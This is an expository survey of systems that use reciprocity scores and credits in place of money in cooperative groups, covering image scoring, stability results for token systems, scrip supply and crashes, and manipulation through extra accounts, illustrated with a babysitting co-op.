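# Exchange by reciprocity scores instead of money in cooperative multi-agent systems: design and evidence

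## How a score can take the place of payment

A reciprocity score is a number that rises when a member of a group provides a service and falls when the member receives one. Groups use these scores to decide who has to serve next and who may ask for help, so members can help one another without paying. In *The Power of Two in Token Systems*, Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz (2024) mention parents who traded babysitting, computers that shared files and food banks that divided donations, but they study hospitals that exchange kidney donors. Other designers have proposed scores for shared car journeys, counted in "altruism points", and for the fast lanes of a motorway. The members can be people, organisations, or programs that act for either.

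### Why favours need a record

Barter requires "a double coincidence, which will rarely happen", as Jevons wrote in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875). In his example, a hunter has plenty of game and wants ammunition, but the people who have ammunition may already have all the game they can eat. Services are even harder to barter than goods because they can't be stored until someone wants them. A couple who need a babysitter on Saturday may know a neighbour who is free that evening, but whose children are grown and who doesn't need babysitting in return.

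*Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (Xu, van der Schaar and Zame, 2018) treats the problem as one of incentives. The recipient of a service gains a benefit *b*, and the provider bears a smaller cost *c*. Each service leaves the group better off by *b* − *c* but the provider worse off by *c*, so she won't provide it unless she has some other reason to.

Something has to tie serving now to receiving later. Money does this, and in principle a good enough memory can too. A proof in monetary theory shows that whatever people can arrange with money, they can also arrange without it if each of them knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. The reverse does not always hold. On this view, money is a rough substitute for a record, and a group that keeps the record may not need money.

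### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping someone because they have helped you, while indirect reciprocity means helping someone because they have helped others. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reviews the evidence on both.

The best-known rule of direct reciprocity is tit for tat, which means cooperating at the first meeting and then copying whatever the partner did last time. It takes very little memory per partner, but the partners have to meet again, and in a large group there are too many partners for anyone to remember. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* gives this as one reason people rely instead on what a person has done for others.

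To exchange help without payment, members need some public measure of each other's character. The simplest is the image score from Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). A member gains a point for each act of help and loses a point for each refusal, and others help only those whose score is high enough. This co-operation can last only if the chance of knowing a recipient's score exceeds *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. If a favour gives the recipient twice what the helper gives up, members must know the score more than half the time.

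People respond to such scores. Milinski describes an experiment he ran with Claus Wedekind on eight groups of ten Swiss students. Students could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4, and they knew the recipient could never repay them. In seven of the groups, the students who received money had on average a better record of giving than those who received nothing.

Which kind of reciprocity works under wider conditions? Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, put both into one model. Let δ be the probability that two members who have just dealt with each other will do so again. Direct reciprocity can sustain full co-operation if

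δ ≥ *c*/*b*,

and indirect reciprocity can do so if

δ ≥ *c* / [*b* + (*n* − 2)((1 − 2ε)*b* − *c*)],

where *n* is the number of members and ε is the chance that an onlooker mistakes help for refusal or the other way round. Take four households and a favour worth twice its cost. Direct reciprocity then needs a one-in-two chance of meeting again. Indirect reciprocity needs only one in four if onlookers never err, since the two households looking on can also reward or punish. If they err 30% of the time, the requirement climbs to 62.5%, and gossip has become worse than useless. The break-even error rate in this example is 25%.

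These are conditions for co-operation to hold once everyone practises it, but a group may not reach that point. When Schmid and colleagues simulated members who copy whoever is doing well, indirect reciprocity did better if members met only a few times, while direct reciprocity did better over many meetings, even when onlookers made no mistakes.

The plain image score also has a flaw. A member loses a point for refusing to help a habitual free rider (someone who takes services and gives few or none), so nobody has a reason to refuse. The usual fix is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Under a rule called standing, members can refuse someone in bad standing without penalty. But then an onlooker has to know whether each refusal was justified, which depends on whether the refusal before it was justified, and so on. One missing entry can make the judgement wrong. By contrast, Milinski points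 out that someone with an image score of +15 still has a good name if a few entries go missing.

A scheme that uses scores instead of payment needs two rules. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls them an action rule, which determines how to treat a member given the reputations, and an assessment rule, which determines how a reputation changes after an act. A designer can easily work out one carefully and forget the other.

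### Four kinds of record

A group that wants to record favours has roughly four options. It can keep a balance between each pair of members, keep a reputation for each member, issue credits that pass from the receiver of a service to the giver, or issue credits and have members bid them for whatever is scarce. Even a very small ledger is enough to show that the choice matters a good deal.

Four households agree to babysit for one another. Each starts with three credits and spends one for each evening of babysitting it receives. The Archers sit for the Bells. The Bells then sit for the Dunns on three evenings, and the Dunns sit once for the Coles. No household refuses another.

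| Household | Evenings given | Evenings received | Image score | Credits held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bells | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Coles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dunns | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Now the Archers want to go out on Saturday, and the other three households could all sit for them. Who should do it?

Pairwise balance selects the Bells because they are the only household that owes the Archers anything, even though they have done three of the five evenings' work so far. The Dunns owe the Bells three evenings in return, but the Bells cannot pass that debt on to the Archers. This is Jevons's coincidence problem again, eased only because the two halves of a swap can happen on different days.

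Under a reputation system, the Coles should probably help the Archers. Strictly, an image score determines only whether the Archers deserve help, which they do because they have helped once. If the group also uses the score to decide who should give help, the obvious candidate is the Coles, who have given nothing. The Dunns have received more than anyone, yet their score equals the Archers' because an image score falls when a member refuses to help, not when a member receives help. Members keep a good reputation after using it, so in this respect reputation differs from money, although Milinski argues that the two work alike.

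**Credits that pass from receiver to giver.** Under the lowest-balance rule, the available member with the fewest credits serves, which here is the Dunns. Afterwards the Archers have three credits and the Dunns two. In the version that Ashlagi and colleagues study, everyone starts at zero and balances may go negative, so the Dunns would stand at −2 and the order of members would be the same. The rule requires somebody who can see all the balances. Xu and colleagues design for networks where nobody can, and there each member serves when asked until its own stock of credits reaches a certain level.

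**When households bid credits, who sits depends on the Saturday.** Suppose one household must stay in and sit, and the four households bid for the three free evenings. The Archers bid 3 credits, the Coles bid 2, and the Dunns, who have a wedding to attend, bid their last 1. The Bells have no plans and bid 0, so they sit. Each winner pays the lowest winning bid, 1 credit, and all four households share the 3 credits equally, 0.75 each. The Bells end with 5.75. They had the most credits but served anyway, because the evening was worth least to them. This is a small example of the karma mechanism, the only one of the four mechanisms in which urgency, a member's private need at that moment, affects who serves.

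Households have no reason to bid honestly if they are asked only once and have nothing at stake, so every one of them would claim an emergency. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem by Aanund Hylland about such one-off decisions with three or more possible outcomes. Under the theorem, any rule that wastes nothing and gives nobody a reason to lie amounts to drawing a member at random and letting that member choose.

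A score can take the place of payment when people compete for the same resource repeatedly, because spending it now can leave them with less for later. In a two-day example, each driver starts with one credit to spend on a fast lane that holds half the traffic, and has a 50% chance of being in a hurry on any given day. A driver who spends the credit on the first day may have none for the second. If an urgent trip matters more than three times as much as an ordinary one, a driver's best choice on the first day is to bid only when in a hurry, whatever the other drivers do.

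### How credits differ from money

Credits differ from money in the rules around them, and hardly at all as objects. Xu and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "tokens" and "fiat money" to mean the same thing. That is correct in their model, where a credit is worthless in itself and members accept it because other members will.

A credit can usually be used for only one thing, such as babysitting. In a closed system, nobody can buy credits with cash or bring them in from outside, so a high salary gives no advantage. Many systems also limit saving. Elokda and colleagues mention a cap above which a member gets no further share of the credits others spend, and they describe related schemes in which members receive a fixed stock to spend within a set period. With a fixed stock, one early mistake can leave a member with nothing until the period ends. When spent credits are returned to the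 members, as they were to the four households, a member who runs out recovers.

Limiting credits to a single purpose has a drawback, because members can't trade one resource for another. Elokda and colleagues prove that merging two credit systems leaves every member at least as well off as before, provided the merged system settles into an equilibrium. Each member can still take its fair share of both resources, and some will prefer to trade part of one for more of the other. But they hesitate to recommend merging. If the same credits could be used for home heating and fast lanes, poorer households might accept cold rooms in exchange for a quicker commute, and the model leaves out the damage to their health. Keeping the systems separate would prevent this trade, but it protects members by giving them less choice.

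### Reasons for avoiding money

If prices already do the job, why bother? Designers give three main reasons, and each is a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

One reason to use scores is that law or custom rules out payment. Ashlagi and colleagues introduce credits as a remedy for settings where payment is "undesirable or repugnant". Kidneys are a clear example, since US law forbids their sale. Where payment is banned, it is more useful to compare scores with having no record at all than with prices.

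Another reason is that incomes are unequal, so a rich driver may outbid a poor one who is in a greater hurry. Elokda and colleagues support this with the history of public resistance to tolls. New York, for example, began charging drivers to enter Manhattan only in January 2025, more than seventy years after the economist William Vickrey first developed the idea for the city's subway, and at a peak of $9 instead of the planned $15. This resistance shows that people dislike tolls, but not that tolls leave the poor worse off, which depends partly on where the revenue goes. Credits don't make everyone equal either. A single parent with two jobs is short of free evenings as well as cash, and members of a babysitting group earn credits by giving up their evenings.

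The last argument for scores is that payment can damage goodwill. A neighbour who gladly minds the children as a favour may feel insulted by an offer of cash, or may start comparing it with what a professional sitter earns. This is plausible, but credits also put a value on the favour, so strict record-keeping might do the same harm. A proper test would compare similar people who exchange favours for cash, for credits, or with no record kept.

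### Yardsticks for a comparison with prices

The monetary benchmark is the same allocation problem solved with real prices. How well a credit system performs relative to that benchmark depends on the measure used.

*Total benefit* is the sum of *b* − *c* over every service. Prices should do well on this measure if everyone has similar means, because the member with the greatest need will pay the most. If means differ, willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need. Credits avoid that problem, but they provide no common unit for comparing needs, so one member's "very urgent" may be another's "mildly inconvenient".

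*The share of requests served* is a simpler measure, and Xu and colleagues use it to define efficiency. In their model every service has the same benefit and cost, so the share served and the total benefit rise together. Outside the model they may not, because a lift to the hospital adds no more to the share served than a lift to the pub does.

*Distribution* is how the gains are divided, both among members and by income. Elokda and colleagues favour Nash welfare, which multiplies the members' gains over some fallback instead of adding them. Gains of 1 and 9 have a larger sum than gains of 4 and 4 but a smaller product (9 against 16), so the even split ranks higher under Nash welfare. If a member exaggerates by doubling all her reported gains, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. Nash welfare doesn't measure how gains vary with income, so a study has to report that separately.

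*Participation over time* matters because members with a large surplus have little reason to serve, and members deep in debt have good reason to leave. Ashlagi and colleagues call a system stable if large surpluses and debts stay rare and if all balances return to zero, on average, within a finite time. They regard stability as necessary for lasting co-operation. Their model has no strategic members, so it is not evidence that stability is enough.

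*Resistance to cheating* depends on the type of record. If newcomers receive three credits, anyone who can open a second account gets three more. If newcomers start at zero and may go into debt, a member can run up a debt, leave and return under another name. A pairwise balance is hard to cheat in this way because a stranger has no claim on anyone, but for the same reason it serves newcomers badly.

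No single kind of evidence covers all five yardsticks. A mathematical model can prove what follows from its assumptions, but not that real members satisfy them. A simulation can test a rule in cases too complex for proof, but the programmer chooses how the simulated members behave. A laboratory experiment can show how people respond when one rule changes, though usually for small stakes and over a short time. Field records can show whether a system lasted among members who were free to leave, but seldom what they would have done with prices.

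## Models of who should serve next

The lowest-balance rule keeps balances under control only if enough members are available at a time, and Ashlagi and colleagues prove that two can be enough.

### One candidate or two

Their model has *n* members, who start with a balance of zero and may go into debt. Each period has four steps:

1. Chance selects one member to ask for a service.
2. Chance selects *d* candidates to provide it. Every member is equally likely to come up in each draw, and the same member can come up more than once.
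3. The candidate with the lowest balance serves. If candidates tie, chance decides between them.
4. The member who asked pays one credit to the member who served.

The member who asks may also be a candidate and serve herself, in which case no credit moves. In a babysitting group, this would be a household that finds its own sitter. Each credit added to one member's balance is subtracted from another's, so the balances always add up to zero.

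When *d* is 1, there is only one candidate to choose from, so each member's balance follows a random walk: it is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, however large it already is. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of requests. In a group of four, a balance will typically be about 6 credits from zero after 100 requests and 19 after 1,000. Each balance keeps returning to zero, but the average wait is infinite. In a group of four or more, after some point the balances are never all zero at the same time again.

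Having more volunteers doesn't help if the group picks the sitter from among them at random. Even if every member is free on Saturday, the members' scores follow the same random walk.

A short calculation shows why a second candidate makes such a difference under the lowest-balance rule. Square every balance and add up the squares, which measures how far the group has spread out. If a member with balance *x* asks and a member with balance *y* serves, the sum changes by

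(*x* − 1)² − *x*² + (*y* + 1)² − *y*² = 2(*y* − *x*) + 2.

The member who asks is chosen at random, so *x* averages zero. With one candidate, *y* also averages zero, and the sum grows by an average of 2 with each service. With two candidates, *y* is the lower of two balances, which equals their average minus half the gap between them. Ignoring cases where the same member is drawn twice, the average change is therefore 2 minus the average gap between two random members' balances. Once the average gap exceeds 2 credits, the balances tend to move back together.

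Computer scientists already knew of a similar effect in queues. If each customer looks at two randomly chosen queues and joins the shorter one, the longest queue is far shorter than if each customer joins a queue at random.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that with two candidates, in a group of any size, the long-run chance of a member holding or owing more than *M* credits is at most 5/*M*. This is a weak bound, since it allows a 50% chance of being more than ten credits from zero. They also prove that the chance falls exponentially as *M* grows, but they can put a number on the starting point only for very large groups and groups of two. In a very large group the chance is at most (1/2)^*M*, or about 0.1% for ten credits, and in a group of two it is exactly (2/3)(1/3)^*M*, or about 0.001%. When they simulated 50 members for 20 million periods, a member's balance was within three credits of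 zero 95% of the time.

Large debts are more common than large surpluses. In a very large group, the share of members with at least *k* + 1 credits settles at the square of the share with at least *k*, and about two-thirds of members have a balance of zero or more. Fewer than 0.2% of members therefore hold four or more credits at any time, while about 5% owe four or more. A member with a large surplus serves only if the other candidate has at least as many credits, so she rarely earns more. A member deep in debt serves nearly every time she is a candidate, but she may request more services while she waits to become one.

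The average member gains just as much with one candidate as with two, because members in this model may always go further into debt and so every request succeeds. Stability instead lowers her risk of giving far more than she receives. The gap between services given and received stays bounded however long she takes part, but the variance of her total payoff keeps growing, because the number of times she asks is also a matter of chance. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that this variance stays bounded, so that even very cautious people would join for a long enough period. The rule still removes much of the risk. When a favour benefits the receiver twice as much as it burdens the provider, the variance per period falls in the long run to about a fifth of what it would be with one candidate.

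The two-candidate result also depends on members being alike, or at least coming up as candidates in proportion to how often they ask. If two members ask equally often, but one is free much more and accounts for 75% of the draws, that member will be the only candidate 56% of the time (0.75²). He makes only 50% of the requests, so he accumulates credits without limit. At 70% of the draws, he would be the only candidate 49% of the time, and the balances would be stable.

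### When no rule can keep balances in check

In many groups, members can serve only some of the others. A household may trust only friends with its children, and a hospital may work only with hospitals nearby. Sentenac, Yang and Yu (2026), in *When do token systems stabilize?*, let the pool of candidates depend on who is asking and find the exact condition for stability. Every group of members must be available to serve at least as often as it asks. In symbols, for every group *S* smaller than the whole membership,

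Pr(*A* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅) ≥ Σ *p*ᵢ, summed over the members *i* of *S*,

where *A* is the set of candidates for a request and *p*ᵢ is the probability that member *i* is the one asking. The left side is the chance that at least one candidate belongs to *S*. The two sides may be equal only if the members of *S* deal with nobody outside it, so that no credits cross its boundary.

If any group fails this test, no selection rule can make the balances stable. A group earns a credit at most as often as one of its members is available, and it spends one every time a member asks, so its total balance drifts down whoever the rule selects. (With exact equality the total has no downward drift, but it can still wander like the balances in the one-candidate case.)

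If every group meets the condition, the lowest-balance rule is enough for stability. When everyone in a group has a lower balance than everyone outside it, the rule selects a provider from that group whenever one is available. By the condition, this happens more often than the group asks for service, so the group catches up. A designer who cares only about stability therefore has no reason to look for a more sophisticated rule based on current balances and availability. Sentenac and colleagues note that Süleyman Kerimov, who co-wrote the two-candidate paper, reached the corresponding result at the same time for groups in which everyone draws on the same pool.

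Their example is a star-shaped network, which the babysitting households can illustrate. The Bells, Coles and Dunns know the Archers but not each other. All four households ask equally often, and each request draws two candidates from the household that asks and those it knows. When the Archers ask, the chance that at least one candidate is an outer household is 15/16. When an outer household asks, each draw is equally likely to produce that household or the Archers, so the chance is 3/4. Overall, the outer households are available

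(1/4)(15/16) + (3/4)(3/4) = 51/64

of the time and ask 48/64 of the time, so they pass. The other groups pass too, and the system is stable.

Now the Evanses join, and they also know only the Archers. The outer households are available

(1/5)(24/25) + (4/5)(3/4) = 99/125

of the time, but they ask 100/125 of the time. No rule can make this system stable.

The Archers build up a surplus because they receive slightly more credits than they spend. On average, four of every five requests come from outer households, and the Archers are the only candidate for one of those four, so they receive one credit. They make only one request themselves in the same five, and occasionally they draw themselves twice and spend nothing.

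The imbalance is tiny, however. Under the best possible rule, the outer households together lose 1/125 of a credit per request, or ten credits in 1,250 requests. At two requests a week, that would take twelve years, and the children in most babysitting groups would have outgrown the need for a sitter by then. Instability in this sense concerns the indefinite future, so a group that narrowly fails the test may never notice the imbalance.

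One new friendship, between the Bells and Coles, would also fix it. The outer households would then be available about 85% of the time, more than the 80% they need, and every other group would pass too.

Sentenac and colleagues then find two obstacles in large random networks where the chance that two members know each other depends on the communities they belong to.

The share of requests a community makes can exceed the share its members are available to serve. The paper calls this the community obstruction. In a larger version of the star, 80% of members belong to an outer community and 20% to a central one. If a central member is four times as likely to know any given person as two outer members are to know each other, half of an outer member's contacts are in the outer community, as are 80% of a central member's. With two candidates per request, at least one outer member is available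 for 79.2% of requests, but outer members make 80% of them. These figures are the same as in the star with four outer households. Recruiting more members in the same proportions would not close the gap.

The individual obstruction affects a single member with too few contacts. With two candidates per request, the average member comes up about twice as often as she asks. A member with fewer than half the average number of contacts will tend to come up less often than she asks, and she slides into debt whatever the rule. A larger group is more likely to include somebody that isolated, so the average number of contacts has to grow with the group. If any two members are equally likely to know each other, the average must exceed

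ln *n* / [1 − (1 + ln *d*)/*d*].

For 1,000 members, this is about 45 contacts per member when each request has two candidates and 23 when it has three. The theorem concerns groups that grow without limit, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a large exchange could run into trouble on a sparse network of friends. If the average number of contacts grows faster than ln *n*, isolated members are no longer a problem and only the community obstruction remains.

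### Running out of credits

Many credit systems don't allow debt. *Analyzing Scrip Systems* (Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2014) studies a system with a fixed number of credits, or "scrip", in which a member with none left can't ask for anything. The selection rule affects the total benefit in this system because members without credits go unserved.

In each period, one random member wants a service that all the others can provide. A successful request adds *b* − *c* to the total benefit, as before. Johnson and colleagues first consider a central planner who values present benefits somewhat more than later ones and decides whether the service goes ahead and who provides it. They prove that the planner should approve every request from a member who has enough credits, and should always select the member with the fewest credits to provide the service.

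Suppose the Archers hold two credits, the Bells and Coles one each, and the Dunns none. The Archers ask for a sitter. If the Dunns sit, every household ends up with one credit, and the next request will succeed. If the Bells sit, the Dunns still have no credits, so there is a one-in-four chance that they will ask next and their request will fail. The proof extends this reasoning to all future requests by showing that moving a credit from a richer member to a poorer one never lowers the expected total, provided the richer member has at least two more credits.

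If the planner can order members to serve, then by the same logic it should want as many credits as possible, because fewer members would run out. But a household with many credits may prefer to stay at home, and Johnson and colleagues next consider a version in which members can refuse.

Most of the results on stability leave that choice out. In the models of Ashlagi and colleagues and Sentenac and colleagues, availability is purely random, whereas a real household that doesn't feel like babysitting can claim to be busy. These models don't limit debt, so a household that always claimed to be busy would go deeper into debt and still get a sitter every time it asked. A real group would probably set a limit. Ashlagi and colleagues suggest that their bounds can help a designer judge whether punishments are necessary, and the bounds give a rough idea of how often an honest member would reach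 such a limit. In a large group with two candidates per request, a member who always served when selected would be more than ten credits in debt less than 0.1% of the time.

### Clearing all the trades at once

A group can also do without running balances by collecting everyone's offers and wants and arranging all the exchanges together. In *Organizing Time Exchanges*, Andersson, Cseh and colleagues (2021) design such a mechanism for members who trade hours of work. Each member must receive exactly as many hours as she gives, so everyone's balance is zero when the round ends. For example, a gardener can work for a lawyer, who advises a language teacher, who teaches the gardener. A computer can find long chains like this that a human coordinator might miss.

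Each member reports whose services she would accept and the most hours she wants from each person. The mechanism finds the balanced sets of exchanges that give nobody an unwanted service and keeps those with the most total hours. It then goes through the members in a fixed order of priority, at each step keeping only the remaining sets that give that member the most hours. The calculation is a standard network-flow problem that computers can solve quickly.

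Andersson and colleagues prove that no member can do better by misreporting what she accepts or how much she wants. Their proof assumes that members care only about the total number of acceptable hours they receive, up to the limits they have set, so an hour of weeding must be worth as much as an hour of legal advice to anyone who accepts both. Without this assumption, a member who preferred legal advice might strike weeding off her list in the hope of getting more advice. An earlier theorem by Tayfun Sönmez implies that if members can have any preferences, no balanced mechanism can be efficient and rule out gains from misreporting while leaving nobody worse off than if they had stayed out.

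The restriction suits a babysitting group better than an exchange that offers both haircuts and legal advice, because one evening of babysitting is much like another. Even for babysitting, it leaves out urgency, since sitting for parents who are going to a wedding counts the same as sitting for parents who are going to the pub.

Priority can also produce harsh results. In an example from Andersson and colleagues, two members offer one hour each, two others offer two hours each, and each pair accepts help only from the other. Only two hours can flow in each direction, and the two-hour member with higher priority gets both. The other gets nothing, although an even split would exchange just as many hours. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a group could draw the priority order at random, which would at least give the two members the same chance.

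Yu and Zhang (2021) prioritize fairness in *Efficient and fair trading algorithms in market design environments*, using an approach they also apply to time exchanges. Members rank the services, and a set of equations determines how much each member gives and receives. The equations can ensure that no member envies another who brought the same resources. But Andersson and colleagues point out that earlier work on exchanges of divisible goods found a conflict between honest reporting and the combination of fairness and efficiency, so a designer may have to choose between them.

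Clearing everything at once also requires people to know in advance what they will need. With a ledger, a household can babysit in March and ask for a sitter in October, but a balanced round has to match the two ahead of time. Andersson and colleagues mention that the order of priority could depend on earlier rounds, which would let past service count. The order would then work as a reciprocity score, and members might misreport in one round to gain a better place in the next. The paper's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single round with a fixed order. It also doesn't address members who receive a service and then fail to provide the one they promised.

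## Models of self-interested members: credit supply, crashes and manipulation

A household that is free on Saturday will still refuse to babysit if the credit isn't worth giving up the evening. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) work out when a credit is worth earning and how this affects the number of credits a group should have.

### Why anyone works for a credit

In each round of the model, a randomly chosen member asks for a service. If that member has no credits, they get nothing. Otherwise, everyone able to help decides whether to volunteer, and a randomly chosen volunteer provides the service at a cost *c*. The member who asked gains a benefit *b* and gives the volunteer one credit. Members value later benefits less than present ones, either because they are impatient or because they may leave the group.

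Suppose the Archers have four credits and the Bells need a sitter. What use is a fifth credit to the Archers? They can already pay for their next four evenings out, and they will probably earn more credits in the meantime. The fifth makes a difference only on the evening when they would otherwise have run out. So they should weigh the cost of sitting now against the benefit of that one later evening, discounted for the wait. In general, a member should work for a *k*th credit only if

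*c* ≤ *D*(*k*) × *b*,

where *D*(*k*) is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps, on average, if it arrives only when a stock of *k* credits runs out. (The member stops working while she has *k* credits and starts again when she has fewer.) A larger stock lasts longer, so *D*(*k*) falls as *k* rises, and eventually another credit isn't worth the work.

For example, each household might want a sitter about once a month and, if it volunteers, sit about once a month. Suppose the benefit of an evening out, *b*, is twice the burden of an evening's sitting, *c*, and households discount the future by 5% a month, perhaps because that is each one's chance of moving away. *D*(*k*) for the first six credits is then 0.95, 0.87, 0.76, 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45. Because *b* is twice *c*, a credit is worth earning if *D*(*k*) is at least 0.5, so a household will sit until it has five credits.

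This is a threshold strategy, in which a member serves only while she holds fewer than *k* credits. The same researchers had introduced it for groups of identical members in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007). It is easy to follow because a member needs to know only her own balance. In a large group of patient members, even someone who could see every balance would gain almost nothing from a more sophisticated strategy.

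One household's best threshold depends on everyone else's. If the others save more, credits become harder to earn and a given stock runs out sooner, so each household wants to save more too. We can therefore find an equilibrium, a set of thresholds that nobody wants to change, by first assuming that everyone will work at any balance, then calculating the best reply, the best reply to that, and so on. For 20 of the households above with 50 credits between them, the best reply to unlimited work is a threshold of six, and the best reply to six is five. The best reply to five is also five, so a threshold of five is an equilibrium.

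A companion paper, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), proves that such an equilibrium exists for any fixed number of credits per member, provided the group is large enough and its members are patient enough. The equilibrium is approximate, meaning that a member could gain at most a tiny amount by changing strategy. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody serves, because earning a credit is pointless if no one else will work for one. No household can restart the exchange alone in that case.

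### How many credits to issue

Suppose for now that all 20 households keep a threshold of five. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007), an earlier paper with the same main title, shows that in the long run every permitted division of the credits among such identical members is equally likely. Lopsided divisions are rare because there are few of them. For example, two credits can go to two different households in 190 ways, but to a single household in only 20.

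The table shows the resulting averages. They come from a formula for large groups, so they are slightly off for a group of 20.

| Credits in the group | Households with none | Households at the threshold | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | under 1% | 34% |
| 20 | 48% | 2% | 52% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 80 | 2% | 48% | 98% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With 10 credits, two-thirds of the households don't have enough credits to hire a sitter. With 100, every household ends up with five and doesn't want a sixth, so nobody will sit even though every household has enough credits to hire a sitter.

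Households wouldn't keep to a threshold of five with 80 credits in circulation, even though that supply looks ideal. Half of them have stopped volunteering, so a household that does volunteer is almost twice as likely to earn a credit as to spend one. Its credits would last so long that *D*(5) falls to 0.27 and *D*(4) to 0.45, and it would do better to stop at three. But if all 20 households stop at three, they have room for only 60 of the 80 credits, so before long every household has at least three and nobody sits.

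This is a crash, and in this example it happens well before 80 credits. With 50 credits, the threshold of five holds and 83% of requests succeed. At about 57 credits, the households lower their threshold to four, which leaves fewer credits idle, and at 58 about 94% of requests succeed. Slightly above 58 credits, no threshold holds and no requests succeed.

Kash and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. As the supply of credits grows toward a critical level, thresholds and the share of members with no credits either fall or stay the same. An equilibrium with service exists at every supply below that level and at none above it. This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, which fixes the supply and then requires members to be patient enough for it, whereas here the members' patience is fixed and the supply grows.

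In principle, the best supply is therefore just below the critical level, but a sensible designer issues fewer credits than that. The designer can't know the critical level exactly, since it depends on how patient the members are and how much they dislike the work, and it changes as people join and leave. For the 20 households, issuing 50 credits instead of 58 lowers the share of requests filled by about 11 percentage points, while issuing 59 lowers it to zero. Kash and colleagues begin with a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington that suffered first from too few credits and then from too many.

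A designer who finds it awkward to withdraw credits can change the price instead. Raising the price of an evening from one credit to two has the same effect as halving the number of credits. If members set prices themselves, a glut of credits should cause inflation rather than a crash, but haggling takes time and free prices can bring speculation, booms and busts. Kash and colleagues suggest that a designer who controls the price treat a crash as a sign that the price needs a small correction. This may be too relaxed, because it relies on members ignoring future price changes when they decide whether to work. Correcting the price also makes service possible again but not certain, because "nobody serves" is still an equilibrium.

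The designer can use members' balances to spot the problem before it becomes that serious. If all members have the same threshold and equal chances of earning and spending, a plot of the logarithm of the share of members at each balance is a straight line that ends at the threshold. In an example from Kash and colleagues, one kind of member finds the work three times as burdensome as the other. The plot breaks at 13 credits, where the more reluctant members stop working, and continues to 20, where the others stop. The designer can read both thresholds from the plot without asking members. Real members are unlikely to calculate their best threshold exactly, so the breaks would be more gradual.

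Xu and colleagues also arrive at thresholds, by a different route. They call the early papers by Kash, Friedman and Halpern "puzzling" and many of the proofs "mysterious", so it is reassuring that their own proofs lead to the same kind of strategy. Their model is harsher because each request goes to a single randomly chosen member, and it fails if that member already has enough credits. If everyone has a threshold of *K* and there are *K*/2 credits per member, the share of requests served is

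(*K*/(*K* + 1))².

This is 69% for a threshold of five, compared with 83% when any willing household can answer. Xu and colleagues also prove that with one credit per member, at most two-thirds of requests succeed, whatever the threshold.

For a threshold of *K* credits, the best supply is *K*/2 credits per member, provided members follow the threshold. If it is too high for their patience, they stop working before they reach it, and if it is too low, they keep working past it. Sometimes the designer does better with a higher threshold and fewer credits. Xu and colleagues compare the best design with one built around a threshold of three, and call the loss from the second "enormous" for all but a narrow range of discount rates. With a threshold of three, members can serve at most 56% of requests, while very patient members could serve close to 100% under the best design. These results describe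 a system that has already settled, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether it would settle from its starting balances. Kash and colleagues prove that balances do settle in their own model once everyone is using a threshold.

### Altruists and hoarders

Some people love children and will babysit for nothing. Kash and colleagues call members altruists if they always volunteer, even for someone who can't pay. A few altruists help everyone else. In the group with 50 credits, suppose altruists meet 20% of requests for free. The other households lower their threshold from five to four, and their average gain per request rises from 0.83 to 1.11 times the cost of an evening's sitting. (This doesn't count what the altruists gain or lose.)

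With 30% altruists, the system crashes. Households get so many evenings free that they use their credits less often, so they wait longer to spend each credit they earn, and eventually earning one isn't worthwhile. Only the altruists still serve, and the average gain falls to 0.6, which is less than with no altruists. Reducing the supply from 50 credits to 45 would make a threshold of four hold again.

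In a large file-sharing network, a tiny fraction of altruistic members can be enough to leave the others with no reason to serve requests. Kash and colleagues model members who can each meet 1% of requests, ask for one file a day, and lose a tenth as much by serving a request as they gain from having one met. With more than 1,145 altruists, no ordinary member has any reason to serve, however large the network is. This result depends on altruists never getting tired or busy, which is plausible for people who leave a computer running but not for babysitters, who can sit for only one family at a time.

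Hoarders also volunteer at any balance, but they want the credits, as some players of online games want gold. They take credits out of circulation. If four of the 20 households hoard, the share of the other households that have no credits rises from 17% to about 25%, even after those households raise their threshold to six.

Hoarders also keep the system from crashing, because they will always work for a credit. A designer can offset hoarding by issuing more credits. Taken literally, the model implies that the supply should be infinite, but Kash and colleagues admit that people would probably stop hoarding credits if they were that easy to get. Issuing more credits may therefore remove the protection against a crash that hoarders provide.

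### Fake accounts

Extra accounts pay off even if they come with no free credits, because they increase a member's chance of being the volunteer who gets the job. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, give a formula for how much this helps. Let *r* be a member's chance of earning a credit when she volunteers, divided by her chance of needing to spend one. With a threshold of *k*, the share of her requests that succeed is

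(*r* − *r*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *r*^(*k*+1)),

or *k*/(*k* + 1) if *r* is exactly 1. For a threshold of five, the share is 49% when *r* is one half, 83% when it is 1, 98% when it is 2 and 99.9% when it is 4. A second account doubles *r*. It is very valuable to someone who struggles to find work, moderately valuable to an average member, and almost worthless to someone who already has plenty of work.

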